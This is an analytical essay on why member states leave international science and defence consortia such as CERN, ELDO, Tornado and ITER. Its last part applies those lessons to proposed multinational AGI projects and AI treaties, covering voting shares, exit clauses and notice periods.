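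Votes on the CERN Council may have mattered as well. When the Council voted on Russia in December 2023, seven of CERN's 23 members were also full members or associates of the Dubna institute. Four of those seven (Hungary, Italy, Serbia and Slovakia) abstained, compared with two of the other 16. If ending the Dubna agreement had required the same majority, the six abstainers could have blocked it by winning over two more countries, and Bulgaria, Germany and Romania all had ties to the institute.

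To end the agreement in January 2030, the Council would have to give notice by July 2029 under its usual six-month rule.

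## Do members leave because the deal is bad for them, or because of politics at home?

The Czech Republic, Poland and Ukraine left the Dubna institute after Russia's invasion, although the institute had not changed what they paid or received. Other governments have left consortia because costs had grown, or because a minister wanted the money for something else. Politics at home often seems to explain when a government tries to leave, while the terms of membership help to explain whether it actually leaves. The evidence is fairly weak, because half of the twelve cases compared below fit both explanations.

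### Two explanations that could be wrong

The payoff explanation is that a member leaves when its share costs more than the project is worth to it, or more than its alternative outside the project. If so, a better offer should persuade it to stay. The explanation would be wrong if members often left deals that were still good for them or turned down offers that covered their losses.

If domestic politics explains withdrawals, members should leave after a budget crisis or a change of government or minister, while the terms of membership stay the same. This explanation would be wrong if most exits followed overruns or broken promises while the same ministers stayed in office.

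The domestic explanation can easily look right by coincidence. If a country gets a new science minister every two years, the minister will have been in office for less than a year half the time. Half of all exits would then fall in a minister's first year, even if ministers made no difference.

### How trouble at home changes the sums

In the earlier three-state example, the shared machine cost 120. A could build its own for 35, so it would stay if it paid no more than that. B and C could build one together for 90, so they would stay only if A paid at least 30.

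If the machine is worth only 32 to A, A would now do without one rather than build its own for 35. A will pay at most 32, and B and C still will not accept less than 30, so a payment between 30 and 32 still keeps A in.

If the machine is worth only 25 to A, no offer will suit all three members. A would pay at most 25, which would leave B and C paying 95 for something they could build for 90. Including A adds 30 to the cost and gives A only 25 in benefit, so the three together are better off if A leaves.

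A budget crisis can cause either result. Suppose the machine is worth 40 to A in normal times, but cuts elsewhere mean that each unit of money would now do 1.25 units of good in hospitals or schools. A should then pay no more than 32 for the machine. If each unit would do 1.6 units of good elsewhere, the limit is 25. A new minister who cares less about physics also lowers the limit.

Trouble at home works by changing the payoffs of membership, so both explanations predict the same exit. Researchers could separate them only by measuring the benefit of membership independently of the decision to leave, which they rarely do. Concorde is a partial exception, because Britain signed and stayed even though a Cabinet committee had advised that normal economic returns could not justify the project. A payoff explanation based only on money therefore fails. Adding the value of good relations with France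 makes the explanation fit, but no evidence could disprove it if researchers can always add another unmeasured benefit.

### Twelve exits and near-exits

| Member and project | Trigger | Offer to stay | Outcome | Returned? | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yugoslavia, CERN, 1961 | Trouble paying its dues | None known | Left | No | Cannot tell |
| Britain, Concorde, 1964–65 | New government, payments deficit, doubled costs | None | Stayed | – | Cannot tell |
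| Britain, ELDO, 1966 | Estimate 71% over budget | Share cut from 39% to 27%, with a spending cap | Stayed | – | Payoff |
| Britain, ELDO, 1968 | Further overrun, soon after a devaluation | Smaller programme within the old ceiling | Left | Joined ESA, its successor | Cannot tell |
| Spain, CERN, 1968 | Shortage of money | 20% discount, when it wanted 50% | Left | 1983 | Cannot tell |
| Britain, Airbus, 1969 | Doubts about sales, no promise of a European engine | None that met its conditions | Left | 1979 | Payoff |
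| United States, solar mission, 1981 | New administration cut NASA's budget | Copy of Europe's spacecraft for about $40m | Cancelled its spacecraft | No | Domestic |
| France, shared fighter, 1985 | Dispute over weight and leadership | None that gave it the lead | Left | No | Payoff |
| Germany, Eurofighter, 1992 | New minister, cost of reunification | Delay and cheaper equipment | Stayed | – | Cannot tell |
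| United States, ITER, late 1990s | Congress cut the fusion budget | None known | Left | 2003, with a smaller share | Cannot tell |
| Austria, CERN, 2009 | Minister wanted the money for other projects | None | Stayed | – | Domestic |
| Czech Republic, Dubna, 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | None known | Left | No | Neither |

Austria is the clearest example of a decision shaped by domestic politics. CERN's terms did not change between the science minister's announcement that Austria would withdraw and the chancellor's veto. Treating a state as a single decision-maker also misses that the minister's department paid for membership while many of the benefits went to others.

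NASA's cancellation in 1981 also fits the domestic explanation, because it came only weeks after the new administration took office, and the administration then turned down a cheaper way to keep the second spacecraft. But the administration may have thought even $40 million was too much, in which case NASA was in the same position as A when the machine was worth only 25.

Britain's bargaining over ELDO in 1966 is good evidence for the payoff explanation, since ministers stayed once they had better terms. Britain's withdrawal from Airbus in 1969 supports it too. The Labour government that had signed the agreement in 1967 was still in office, but the aircraft's prospects and the choice of engine had changed. The Conservatives came to power in 1970 and did not rejoin.

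In some of the unclear cases, domestic politics and the terms of the deal each explain part of what happened. A new German minister started the Eurofighter dispute, and Germany's partners ended it with a better offer. A new British government tried to leave Concorde but stayed when its lawyers warned of large damages. The United States returned to ITER after the other members had halved the reactor's cost, but by then it also had a new president.

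The Czech Republic left Dubna for a political reason, but that reason was Russia's invasion of Ukraine rather than a budget or a new minister. The Czech government had changed two months before the invasion, but Poland and Ukraine also left without having had a recent change of government.

### How far can twelve cases be trusted?

Four of the twelve cases are British, all under the same Labour government. Britain is probably over-represented because its Cabinet papers are open and many of the people involved later told their stories. Two of the three cases that favour the payoff explanation come from that government, so those two are not really independent of each other.

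Looking mainly at famous quarrels also makes both causes seem more powerful than they are. CERN has had at least about a dozen members for some seventy years, or more than 800 years of membership in total. If each country changed its government every four years, there were at least 200 changes of government, but only two members have withdrawn. Bad deals do not usually lead to exits either. None of the seven governments buying the A400M cancelled, although the contract allowed it.

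Similarly, partners probably make their best offers to members they think they can keep, so offers look more effective than they would be if partners made them to everyone.

### What larger studies have found

Two political scientists, Inken von Borzyskowski of Oxford and Felicity Vabulas of Pepperdine University, have tried to avoid this bias by searching a news database and the archives of international organisations for every exit they could find. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026), they report 488 exits since 1914, involving 198 countries and 534 organisations. Of these, 387 were withdrawals, or three to four a year, and the rest were suspensions. They combined statistical tests with six case studies, which drew heavily on interviews with policymakers, according to Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2026).

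They found that countries were more likely to leave when their preferences had diverged from those of other members, and when their power was declining. A declining country expects to have less influence later, so it has a reason to force a decision now. Britain in the 1960s fits this description quite well.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas see withdrawal mainly as a way of bargaining for change, which is close to the payoff explanation. By some calculations, governments carry out about 10 per cent of their threats to leave. In 2018, for example, the United States gave notice that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, negotiated lower costs and then cancelled the notice. The Netherlands left the International Whaling Commission in 1959 and returned in 1962, after the commission had changed its policies.

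But threats are hard to count. Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi (2025) found more than 120 threats to leave regional organisations since 1945 and more than 50 actual exits. If governments had carried out a tenth of those threats, only about 12 of the exits would have followed a threat.

The domestic explanation also has some support. Canada left three organisations in the early 2010s after passing an austerity budget. But von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no systematic link between withdrawal and either populism or nationalism, since many nationalist governments never leave any organisation. Other political scientists did find a link with nationalism. Researchers also disagree about whether more powerful organisations lose more members.

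Neither explanation is clearly better supported, because a new government may cause a country's preferences to diverge from its partners'. The data do not measure whether each member was paying more than it gained.

One exit does not usually lead to others, though the risk is higher when a powerful country leaves. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries did the same over the next five years. They may simply have shared Britain's complaints.

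About half of the countries that withdraw later return to the same organisation, although an earlier article gives 40 per cent. Three of the eight departures in the table above ended in a return, not counting Britain's move from ELDO to ESA.

The earlier article, *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024), looked at what happened to the organisations left behind. It followed 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, and 136 of them died. Withdrawals in general made no measurable difference to an organisation's survival. But the estimates imply that a founder's withdrawal made death in the following year about five times as likely, with a margin of error from about 1.4 to 20 times.

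That result probably rests on only two or three deaths, because there were 74 withdrawals by founders and fewer than 1 per cent of organisations died in a typical year. In the article's data, organisations also survived better after an economically powerful member left, perhaps because they reformed or the member came back. This is weak evidence, because at the normal death rate fewer than one organisation would be expected to die in the year after 100 such withdrawals, even if the withdrawals had no effect.

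These results apply only loosely to technology consortia. The data cover treaty-based organisations with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. CERN and ESA meet that definition, but Concorde, which involved two governments, and NASA's agreements with single partners do not. The data also leave out members that stay but stop paying.

### What exit clauses do

Most treaties have clauses on how a state may leave, but the legal scholar Helfer (2005) pointed out in *Exiting Treaties* that researchers had long paid them little attention. These clauses matter for the payoff explanation because they let a government leave without breaking the law, which removes the risk of damages that helped keep Britain in Concorde.

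Lawyers presume that a state may not withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause, and that it may not leave only part of a treaty. *Exiting Custom* (Helfer 2010) discusses both presumptions, along with the duties to act in good faith and give reasonable notice. A state also remains responsible for violations it committed before it left. ESA's optional programmes are useful partly because its Convention expressly allows partial exit, which lawyers would otherwise presume is not allowed.

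Exit clauses are more common in organisations that decide by majority vote than in those that need unanimity, probably because they protect members that can be outvoted. Intelsat's small members, for example, could easily be outvoted but could also leave easily.

Easy exit does not seem to cause many withdrawals. CERN and the space station both make leaving simple, yet few members have left. Notice periods may even prevent some exits. Most organisations require six months to a year, which is long enough for a government to change its mind or lose an election. The United States announced its withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO) during Donald Trump's first term and cancelled it before it took effect. A notice period is less likely to prevent an exit when the deal itself is bad, unless the partners use the time to improve it.

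### The American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

The data on withdrawals end in 2022, so the second Trump administration provides a new test. On 7 January 2026 the president ordered officials to leave 66 bodies, 31 of them part of the United Nations. The reason given in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) is that membership was "contrary to the interests of the United States". The list includes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine, but not ITER.

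The timing favours the domestic explanation, because the government had changed and it is unlikely that 66 bodies had all started offering worse terms. But the choice of bodies fits the payoff explanation better. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, whose analysis was published by the UN University, one of the bodies on the list, point out that the United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations and only a handful are on the list. It is staying in the World Bank, where it has the most votes, and in the UN itself, where it has a veto.

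They also maintain that withdrawals are not increasing, but that claim looks less secure than it did in 2022. They name four formal organisations on the list, so a single order covers at least as many withdrawals as the world used to make in an average year. In September the United States also gave notice that it would leave a European anti-corruption group that only Russia and Belarus had left before, according to ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel in latest shift* (2026).

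The United States' withdrawal from the WHO shows how little a financial condition can do to stop a determined government. Fierce Healthcare's *US to officially exit WHO despite unpaid fees totaling $260M* reported that a resolution of Congress allows the country to leave only if it has paid what it owes for the current financial year. It left on 22 January 2026 without paying. The arrears began under President Biden, with half of the debt dating from 2024, according to Health Policy Watch's *Stars and Stripes No Longer Flying at WHO*. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) lists the Trump administration's stated reasons for leaving: the WHO's handling of the pandemic, its failure to reform and political influence from other members.

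The Paris climate agreement may provide a clearer test of the domestic explanation. The American withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31*, 2026). That November, after the Democrats won the congressional elections, American politicians at the UN climate conference promised that the country would return "with humility" (Volcovici, *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*, 2026). If a new president rejoins on the same terms, the change of government will be the obvious explanation.

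The International Energy Agency (IEA) is a better test of whether an offer can stop a member from leaving. The United States provides about a quarter of its funding. In September 2026 the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that the United States would leave unless the agency concentrated less on climate change. Offshore Engineer's *US Threatens to Leave IEA Unless Agency Reforms on Climate Issues* (2026) quotes him expressing a "strong preference" for reform. If the agency makes the changes he wants and the United States leaves anyway, that will be evidence against the payoff explanation.

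## Do strategic projects break up more often than basic science?

The record gives only weak support to the idea that governments quarrel more over strategic projects than over basic science. One might expect them to, because a fighter aircraft brings profits and military power, while a particle accelerator mostly produces papers that anyone can read. In the count below, eight of 15 strategic projects broke up, compared with four of seven in basic science. Most of the strategic ones broke up before the partners had committed to building anything. Those that got past that point held together at least as well as the scientific ones.

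### What makes a project strategic?

Governments can call almost anything strategic, so a fair test needs to define the term by features an outsider can check. A project is more strategic if one member can keep profits or a military advantage from it for itself, if members keep secrets from one another, if governments have a national industry to protect, and if rival suppliers sell something similar.

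A combat aircraft has all four features. Hartley (2008), in *European defense industrial policy and the United Kingdom's defense industrial base*, reported that about 80 per cent of EU defence equipment purchases in 2004, by value, were exempted from the EU's procurement rules on national security grounds. Elsewhere Hartley counted eight competing types of combat aircraft within NATO. CERN has at most one of the four, in that its members watch how many contracts their firms win.

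Other projects fall in between. Airbus had profits to divide, industries to protect and a rival in Boeing, but few military secrets. The space station gives work to national industries but offers little that one partner could keep for itself. ITER's members hope to use what they learn in their own power stations. Classifying the station as strategic and ITER as science is therefore a matter of judgement.

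### Why should a fighter be harder to share?

What partners learn from a joint project can help them leave it. In 1965 Britain and France agreed to develop a combat aircraft with wings that swung back for high speed. *The Birth of Tornado* (2002), the Royal Air Force Historical Society's record of a seminar by people who worked on these aircraft, describes how the British Aircraft Corporation and Dassault disagreed about where the wings should pivot and how mechanics should remove the engines. They planned a joint study to settle this but never carried it out, because Dassault was concentrating on its own swing-wing aircraft, the Mirage G. France withdrew in June 1967, and the British firm later used its research on the Tornado.

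Disputes over leadership have also stopped projects early. The Royal Air Force's *Eurofighter Typhoon* reports that the European Combat Aircraft, a forerunner of the 1985 fighter plan, collapsed in 1981 partly because of disagreements with France over who would lead and which engine to use.

Secrecy may prevent projects from starting at all. The National Audit Office's *Maximising the benefits of defence equipment co-operation* (2001) found that the more technically advanced Western European countries avoided joint research on electronic warfare and sensors because they feared losing their lead. In 1997–98 Britain spent 2.2 per cent of its research money for electronic warfare and directed-energy weapons on joint programmes, compared with 8.4 per cent across all fields.

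A laboratory such as CERN avoids much of this. Its accelerators are in one place, so a member cannot take its share home. Most members pay too little for one exit to endanger the laboratory, and physicists from many countries will campaign against an exit, as they did when Austria proposed to leave. Publishing the results is a weaker safeguard, because a country that stops paying can still read them for free.

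### What do joint arms projects cost?

The National Audit Office found five programmes for which officials had estimated the development cost of both a joint and a national version. The last column is based on an assumed equal split of the joint cost between the partners.

| Project | Partners | Joint cost as a share of national cost | Each partner's share of national cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurofighter | 4 | 196% | 49% |
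| Common New Generation Frigate | 3 | 179% | 60% |
| Tornado | 3 | 161% | 54% |
| Merlin helicopter | 2 | 143% | 72% |
| TRACER armoured vehicle | 2 | 141% | 71% |

Joint development cost more in total but less for each partner. The totals are close to what cost estimators' rule of thumb predicts, which is that total cost rises with the square root of the number of partners. Under that rule, two, three and four partners would spend 141, 173 and 200 per cent of what one country would spend alone. The match means little if officials used the same rule to make their estimates, and nobody built the national versions to check those estimates.

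Joint production also saves less than it could. Two countries that pool equal orders double the output. Consultants to the National Audit Office estimated that doubling output could cut the cost of each item by up to 10 per cent, but that joint projects achieved only about half the usual saving. Fair return and separate national production lines wasted the rest.

A country has little reason to leave over these inefficiencies if it would then have to develop the same equipment alone, but it has more reason if it can buy a finished foreign product and avoid most of the development cost.

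Joint projects also lose time. The 36 that Britain was developing or buying in early 1999 were an average of 28 months late, and their managers attributed 11 of those months to the collaboration. In one case, Germany cut its order for gun-locating radars from 28 to five, which raised the price of each by a quarter. The partners needed 42 months to reduce the cost and get new approvals.

National projects run late too. Davies compared 31 national and 22 collaborative British defence projects from 1999 to 2013. The national ones were on average 22 months late and 5 per cent over their approved cost, while the collaborative ones were 17 months late and 5 per cent under. The cost comparison makes collaboration look better than it should, because Davies counts finished products bought from abroad as collaborative projects. All five collaborative projects that went over budget were joint developments.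 Hartley and Braddon (2014), in *Collaborative projects and the number of partner nations*, found no evidence that having more partners lengthened development, though their sample was small.

None of these studies gives a cancellation rate. In the few years to 2001, Britain pulled out of a military communications satellite, the Horizon frigate and the production of an anti-tank missile. Three exits against those 36 programmes is about one in twelve, but this is a crude figure for one country over a short period. The studies also do not cover laboratories.

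### How Tornado kept three of its six partners

The Tornado had all four strategic features and still entered service. By January 1968 Britain had cancelled its own TSR2 bomber, lost its French partner and cancelled an order for American F-111s. Britain then joined West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Canada, which wanted to replace their F-104 fighters. Belgium and Canada dropped out in 1968 and the Netherlands in 1969, all during the studies and before full development began in July 1970.

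The partners divided the work according to the orders each declared, as they later did for Eurofighter. Germany declared 600 aircraft in 1969 but cut this to 420 in 1970 and 324 in 1972, while Britain's figure stayed at 385. By then the programme had its headquarters in Munich. Anthony Skingsley, who had worked on the Royal Air Force's requirements, told the seminar that his colleagues had known Germany would never buy 600, and called it "a confidence trick". William Stewart, a senior British official on the project, said Britain had also understated its own order at first.

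Britain and Germany also gave up some of their work to keep Italy in the project. Italy's orders entitled it to 11 per cent of the work, which would have given it almost no influence. The other two each gave it 2 percentage points of their share, so Italy got 15 per cent of the work for 11 per cent of the cost.

The governments approved development in stages, and at several checkpoints a member could leave without paying compensation, but none of the remaining three did. Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary, reportedly expected each of them to want to cancel at some point, but never all at once. Having doubts at different times protects a project only if the other members can persuade the doubter to stay or can manage without it. All three had good reason to stay. British officials thought a national aircraft would cost perhaps £100 million more to develop, and German and Italian industry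 lacked the experience to build one alone.

Sharing technology did not break up the partnership either. Rolls-Royce offered to transfer its know-how to German and Italian firms while competing with American companies for the engine contract. Germany joined Britain and Italy again for Eurofighter, although this know-how should have made it more independent. In 2026 it still lacked the skills to lead a fighter design.

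The Tornado first flew in August 1974. According to Stewart, who had chaired the programme's board, development and production together cost within 1 per cent of the original estimate, excluding the special costs of a later fighter version. Another speaker, the electronics supplier Peter Hearne, thought that an improved Buccaneer, an existing British bomber, would have been much cheaper. His firm had worked on that proposal, but he accepted that a national project would have been easier to cancel.

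### Counting the break-ups

In the table, a project counts as broken up if it collapsed, split into rivals, never found the partners it sought, or lost a part that only one partner was supplying. Airbus, Tornado and ITER each lost members during the design stage but carried on, so they count as survivors.

| Outcome | Strategic | Basic science |
|---|---|---|
| Broke up before the partners committed to build | Anglo-French swing-wing aircraft, European Combat Aircraft, 1985 fighter, NATO frigate, Horizon frigate, Franco-German fighter | Super Collider |
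| Broke up afterwards | ELDO's rocket, Gateway | Solar mission, ExoMars, Mars Sample Return |
| Built or still running | Concorde, Airbus, Tornado, Eurofighter, A400M, Intelsat, space station | CERN, ITER, Dubna institute |

After the partners had committed to build, two of nine strategic projects broke up, compared with three of six basic science projects. National industries may explain the difference. Governments find it hard to agree on a design because each wants the best work for its own firms. But once those firms have the contracts, cancelling the project eliminates jobs in every partner country. A Mars mission employs far fewer people, so it is easier to cancel.

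The sample is too small to support a firm conclusion. Adding the Gemini telescopes, the European XFEL and the European Southern Observatory, all of which survived, would lower the failure rate for science projects to 40 per cent (four of ten), against 53 per cent for strategic projects. A gap of that size could easily arise by chance. Scientific projects that never got beyond talks are also easy to miss. For example, the table omits the world accelerator that physicists discussed for almost thirty years.

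The cases are also not independent. France took part in all six early strategic break-ups, and Dassault in four. The Horizon frigate grew out of the NATO frigate, an eight-country project that Davies says collapsed in 1989 over differing requirements, budgets and timetables. All four science failures were American projects or followed American withdrawals. The table may therefore reflect French aircraft design and American budgets more than any difference between strategic projects and basic science.

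### Do size or leadership explain it better?

The number of partners does not predict break-ups very well. The Anglo-French aircraft failed with two partners and the NATO frigate with eight, while CERN has lasted and now has 25. The size of each share probably matters more. Suppose every member of every project has a 1 per cent chance of leaving each year. A laboratory with 20 equal members would lose one about every five years, and each loss would raise the others' bills by about 5 per cent. A fighter project with three equal partners would lose one about every 33 years, but the other two would then pay 50 per cent more. The fighter project is therefore more likely to collapse, even though its members are no more likely to leave.

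A single leader does not reliably hold a project together either. Britain lost confidence in the joint company that was supposed to run Horizon, but a joint company also ran Tornado. *MoD must address deficiencies in F-35 fighter jet programme* describes delays and poor availability in the American-led F-35 programme, but Britain has remained a partner. Britain paid only about 10 per cent of the cost of an early phase, so it had limited influence over the design. NASA also led most of its joint missions, but it cancelled them itself.

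Of the four strategic features, the existence of rival suppliers seems to explain the most, and it also matters in basic science. Western European governments stayed out of the Super Collider because they had CERN, and France could refuse a shared fighter because it had Dassault. Tornado's last three partners and Intelsat's first members had no comparable alternative, and they stayed. This does not explain why the United States left ITER in the 1990s, since it had no other reactor like it.

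## What do these cases imply for an AI project controlled by several states?

Joint projects have tended to break up when a member could get something similar elsewhere. A joint project to build advanced AI would have this problem from the start, because private companies already lead the field and the United States could probably continue without partners. The older cases are still useful on money, votes and how far to trust governments' promises, but they are a poorer guide to what happens after a member leaves. A country that leaves an AI project might keep a working copy of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the system behaves, whereas one that leaves an accelerator project loses the machine.

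### Intelsat for AGI

The most detailed plan is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published as work in progress. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries important to chip production: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Others, including China, could join later. Members would ban the largest training runs outside the project and hire existing companies to do the project's work.

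The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Later members and companies could buy 23 per cent. Countries that followed the rules would receive the last 10 per cent free. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the paying members split that sum in proportion to their equity, the United States would pay about $578 billion and the other founders would pay about $21 billion each on average.

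Under the plan, votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies would have no votes. The United States could settle most matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, but the draft treaty attached to the plan leaves out the second condition. Under that draft, if only the founders held voting shares at first, the United States would have 52 of 67 votes, or 78 per cent, and could make even major decisions alone. If the total also included non-voting shares, it would need the support of almost every other founder.

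The draft treaty has no withdrawal clause either, although Concorde showed how much trouble that can cause.

### An American-led partnership or a European laboratory

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would be modeled on the F-35 fighter program, whose partners get different levels of access depending on what they pay. The American government would make decisions after consulting its allies, who could withdraw if they disagreed. The partners would begin with a pilot project and decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger one.

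Under plans for a "CERN for AI", governments would share the cost of computers too expensive for any one of them. Belfield reported in 2024 that the European Commission was considering CERN-inspired proposals worth €100 billion over five to seven years.

The closest official step so far is much smaller. On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit research laboratory. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) puts its initial funding at more than €1 billion, including €800 million over five years from private partners such as the American chip company AMD. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the expected start of work as the second quarter of 2027.

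Companies are supplying most of the announced money, so a company's exit could hurt the laboratory more than a government's. The EU plans to spend more on computers than on this laboratory. ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) reports a plan to invest €10 billion in seven large AI computing centres.

Governments could also forgo a joint project and let any country buy shares in the leading AI companies. A country could then share the profits without a treaty and leave by selling its shares, as BAE Systems left Airbus. But a small shareholder has little control, and the home government could still restrict the company's exports. Forethought tentatively prefers a joint project to regulated private development, because a single developer would have less reason to rush. It accepts that private development might produce more innovation and concentrate power less.

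### Two draft exit clauses

The most specific exit terms come from proposals to limit AI rather than build it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. Superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. A state could withdraw only if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, and only with 12 months' notice.

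During that year the departing state would have to surrender or disable its chipmaking equipment and every cluster of more than about 16 advanced chips, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. After it left, the remaining members could still sabotage or bomb its facilities if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go beyond the precedents they found. They also note that sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme after it left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

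Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends only four months' notice of withdrawal. Finke considers a country outside the agreement that has enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months. A member that gave notice when building began would therefore be free to respond as the outsider finished, whereas a 12-month notice period would bind it for another eight months. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would include no withdrawal clause.

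| Proposal | Who decides | How a member leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Votes by equity, 52% for the United States | No withdrawal clause |
| American-led partnership | The United States, after consulting allies | Allies can withdraw |
| Superintelligence treaty | A council led by the United States and China | 12 months' notice, surrender of chips |
| Finke's agreement | The signatories | Four months' notice, or when the five-year term ends |

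A long notice period protects the members that stay, while a short one protects a member that feels threatened by a non-member. A joint development project probably needs the longer period, because departing members would know how to build what the others were building.

### Notice and exit fees

Long notice periods suit CERN and the space station, where a departing member can safely keep working with its partners until the last day. In an AI project, the other members would want to cut off a departing member's access to the weights immediately. But a government that expected this would have a reason to copy what it needed before giving notice.

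ITER is the best precedent for an exit fee, since a member that leaves still owes its share of construction costs. Such a fee can be hard to collect, as when the United States left the World Health Organization without paying what it owed. A deposit would be safer, although a dominant partner might refuse to pay one.

The fee for leaving might also have to rise over time. Suppose, with invented figures, that a member values its share of a finished AI system at 50 and sole control of the system at 100. Early in the project, it has a one-in-five chance of finishing alone, so leaving is worth 20 and it stays. Near the end, when it has the weights and the know-how, its chance is nine in ten. Leaving is then worth 90, so only a fee above 40 would keep it in.

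In the older consortia, sunk costs usually made a late exit less attractive. Partners also took a long time to become independent using shared know-how, as Germany found with fighter aircraft. In an AI project, however, a member could use copied model weights immediately if it had enough chips to run and improve the model. The temptation to leave with a copy would therefore be strongest for the United States, which would have half of the computing power under Forethought's plan.

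### Joining by stages

Members could choose which training runs to fund, as ESA's members do with its optional programmes. Forethought proposes selling equity in stages to pay for successive runs, and Belfield compares gradual investment to CERN's series of ever larger accelerators. Either arrangement would let a cautious government start with a modest sum.

A state that stays out of an ESA satellite programme can usually join the next one on equal terms. In AI, each model may help to build the next, so a member that skipped one stage could fall too far behind to contribute to another. It would also be exposed to any harm done by the model, even though it had not paid for it. Members could not opt out of the ban on training models outside the project, because the project would then lose the monopoly that is meant to let it slow down.

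### Paying with computing time

ITER's members contribute mainly parts rather than money, and the European laboratory's members plan to contribute partly in computing time. The Élysée puts the amount at 100 million hours a year for five years on GPUs, the chips used to train AI. That equals about 11,400 chips running continuously, while Belfield thought the largest training run in 2030 might need tens of millions of chips.

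Computing time is a better contribution in kind than a section of a reactor, because it does not have to fit anyone else's part. If one member withdrew, the others could in principle rent a replacement. But chips improve quickly, so a government could honour a five-year promise of GPU hours with old machines. An agreement should therefore specify the amount of computation as well as the hours.

### Vote caps and a promise to renegotiate

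Forethought's proposal gives the United States a majority of the votes because Forethought doubts that Washington would join on worse terms, although Intelsat later capped any member's share of the vote at 40 per cent. Belfield thinks the American government would reject any system in which it might be outvoted, so he proposes consulting the allies instead. NASA's partners in Gateway had little more than consultation when NASA halted the project.

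A vote helps only if the losing side has to respect the result. Intelsat's satellites were of little use without ground stations in other countries, whereas an AI model can run entirely in one country. Staying out would also cost the American government little, because private investors are already paying for the leading systems. If it joined Forethought's project, it would be spending public money to gain partners who could sometimes block what it wanted to do.

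The plan also copies Intelsat in making its first agreement temporary. The members would have to replace it within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's members could bargain for better terms because the United States still wanted a worldwide network. Five years after AGI, whoever controlled the system might not need anything from the other members, who would then lack that leverage.

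The timing therefore seems wrong for AI. The smaller members would do better to renegotiate before AGI, while the United States still needed their chips and money. They should also settle what happens if the talks fail, since slow talks prolonged Comsat's majority at Intelsat. Under Finke's proposal, the agreement would end after five years unless the parties agreed on how to continue, so no member could keep its advantage by delaying. But in a development project, an automatic end might suit a member that was ready to go on alone.

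### Parts that others cannot replace

Chip production could bind members together, as mutual dependence did on the space station. Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories, and Japanese and Korean suppliers are hard to replace. Forethought argues that the United States depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites. Belfield suggests that allies shut out of an American project could threaten to pool these resources in a project of their own, but doubts that Japan or South Korea would risk losing American military protection.

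Unlike the station's fuel, however, chips do not run out, so allies could slow the building of new data centres but not switch off existing ones. Forethought therefore wants data centres to have kill switches that all the founders' leaders can use. It also wants the model weights encrypted and divided among the founders, so that two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock them. Scher and colleagues suggest chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences.

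These devices would give partners leverage over the United States that NASA's partners never had. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals of this kind depend on technology that is not yet good enough to enforce a treaty. Dividing the weights protects stored copies better than copies in use, because a data centre must use the weights to run the model. If each of the nine founding governments could use the kill switch alone, any one of them could stop the project.

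### Who stays outside?

CERN could do its work whether or not the Soviet bloc had a laboratory at Dubna, but an AI project that hoped to slow down safely would have to consider what everyone outside it was doing. Finke estimates that China is about seven months behind the United States.

The proposals disagree about China's role. Belfield considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable because of the risk of espionage, Forethought would invite China as a later member, and Scher and colleagues would give it a leading role in the halt. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) describes a similar choice in AI diplomacy, where Western agreements tend to accept fewer members so that those members share political values, while the new organisation that China backs is open to all. Broad membership would leave fewer rivals outside the project, but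 it would also make a member that broke the rules harder to punish, as Russia's place in ITER shows.

### Do the analogies mislead?

Belfield argues that CERN, ITER and the space station are misleading models because they are mainly scientific and have little military value. A stolen AI model might change the balance of power in a way that a stolen detector design would not. The older projects also had years to settle disputes. Eurofighter's partners spent several months of 1992 renegotiating their agreement, and an AI company might release a better model in that time. Finke adds that a global AI project could become powerful compared with any of its members, which gives governments an unusual reason not to create it.

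Forethought accepts that AI has higher stakes and more important military uses than communications satellites, and that private companies play a larger part in it, but still sees Intelsat as proof that governments can share a commercially and strategically important technology. This is fair for Intelsat's early years, but the United States wanted partners then for Cold War prestige. An AI project would need another reason to take on partners, and sharing the cost is a weak one while investors are willing to pay.

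The better argument for using these cases is that they show how governments behave. Negotiators who drafted an AI treaty that relied on steady American funding or honest declarations would be ignoring a good deal of experience. But there is no comparable case of a member leaving with a copy of the finished product, so precedent would help negotiators least with the exit clause.
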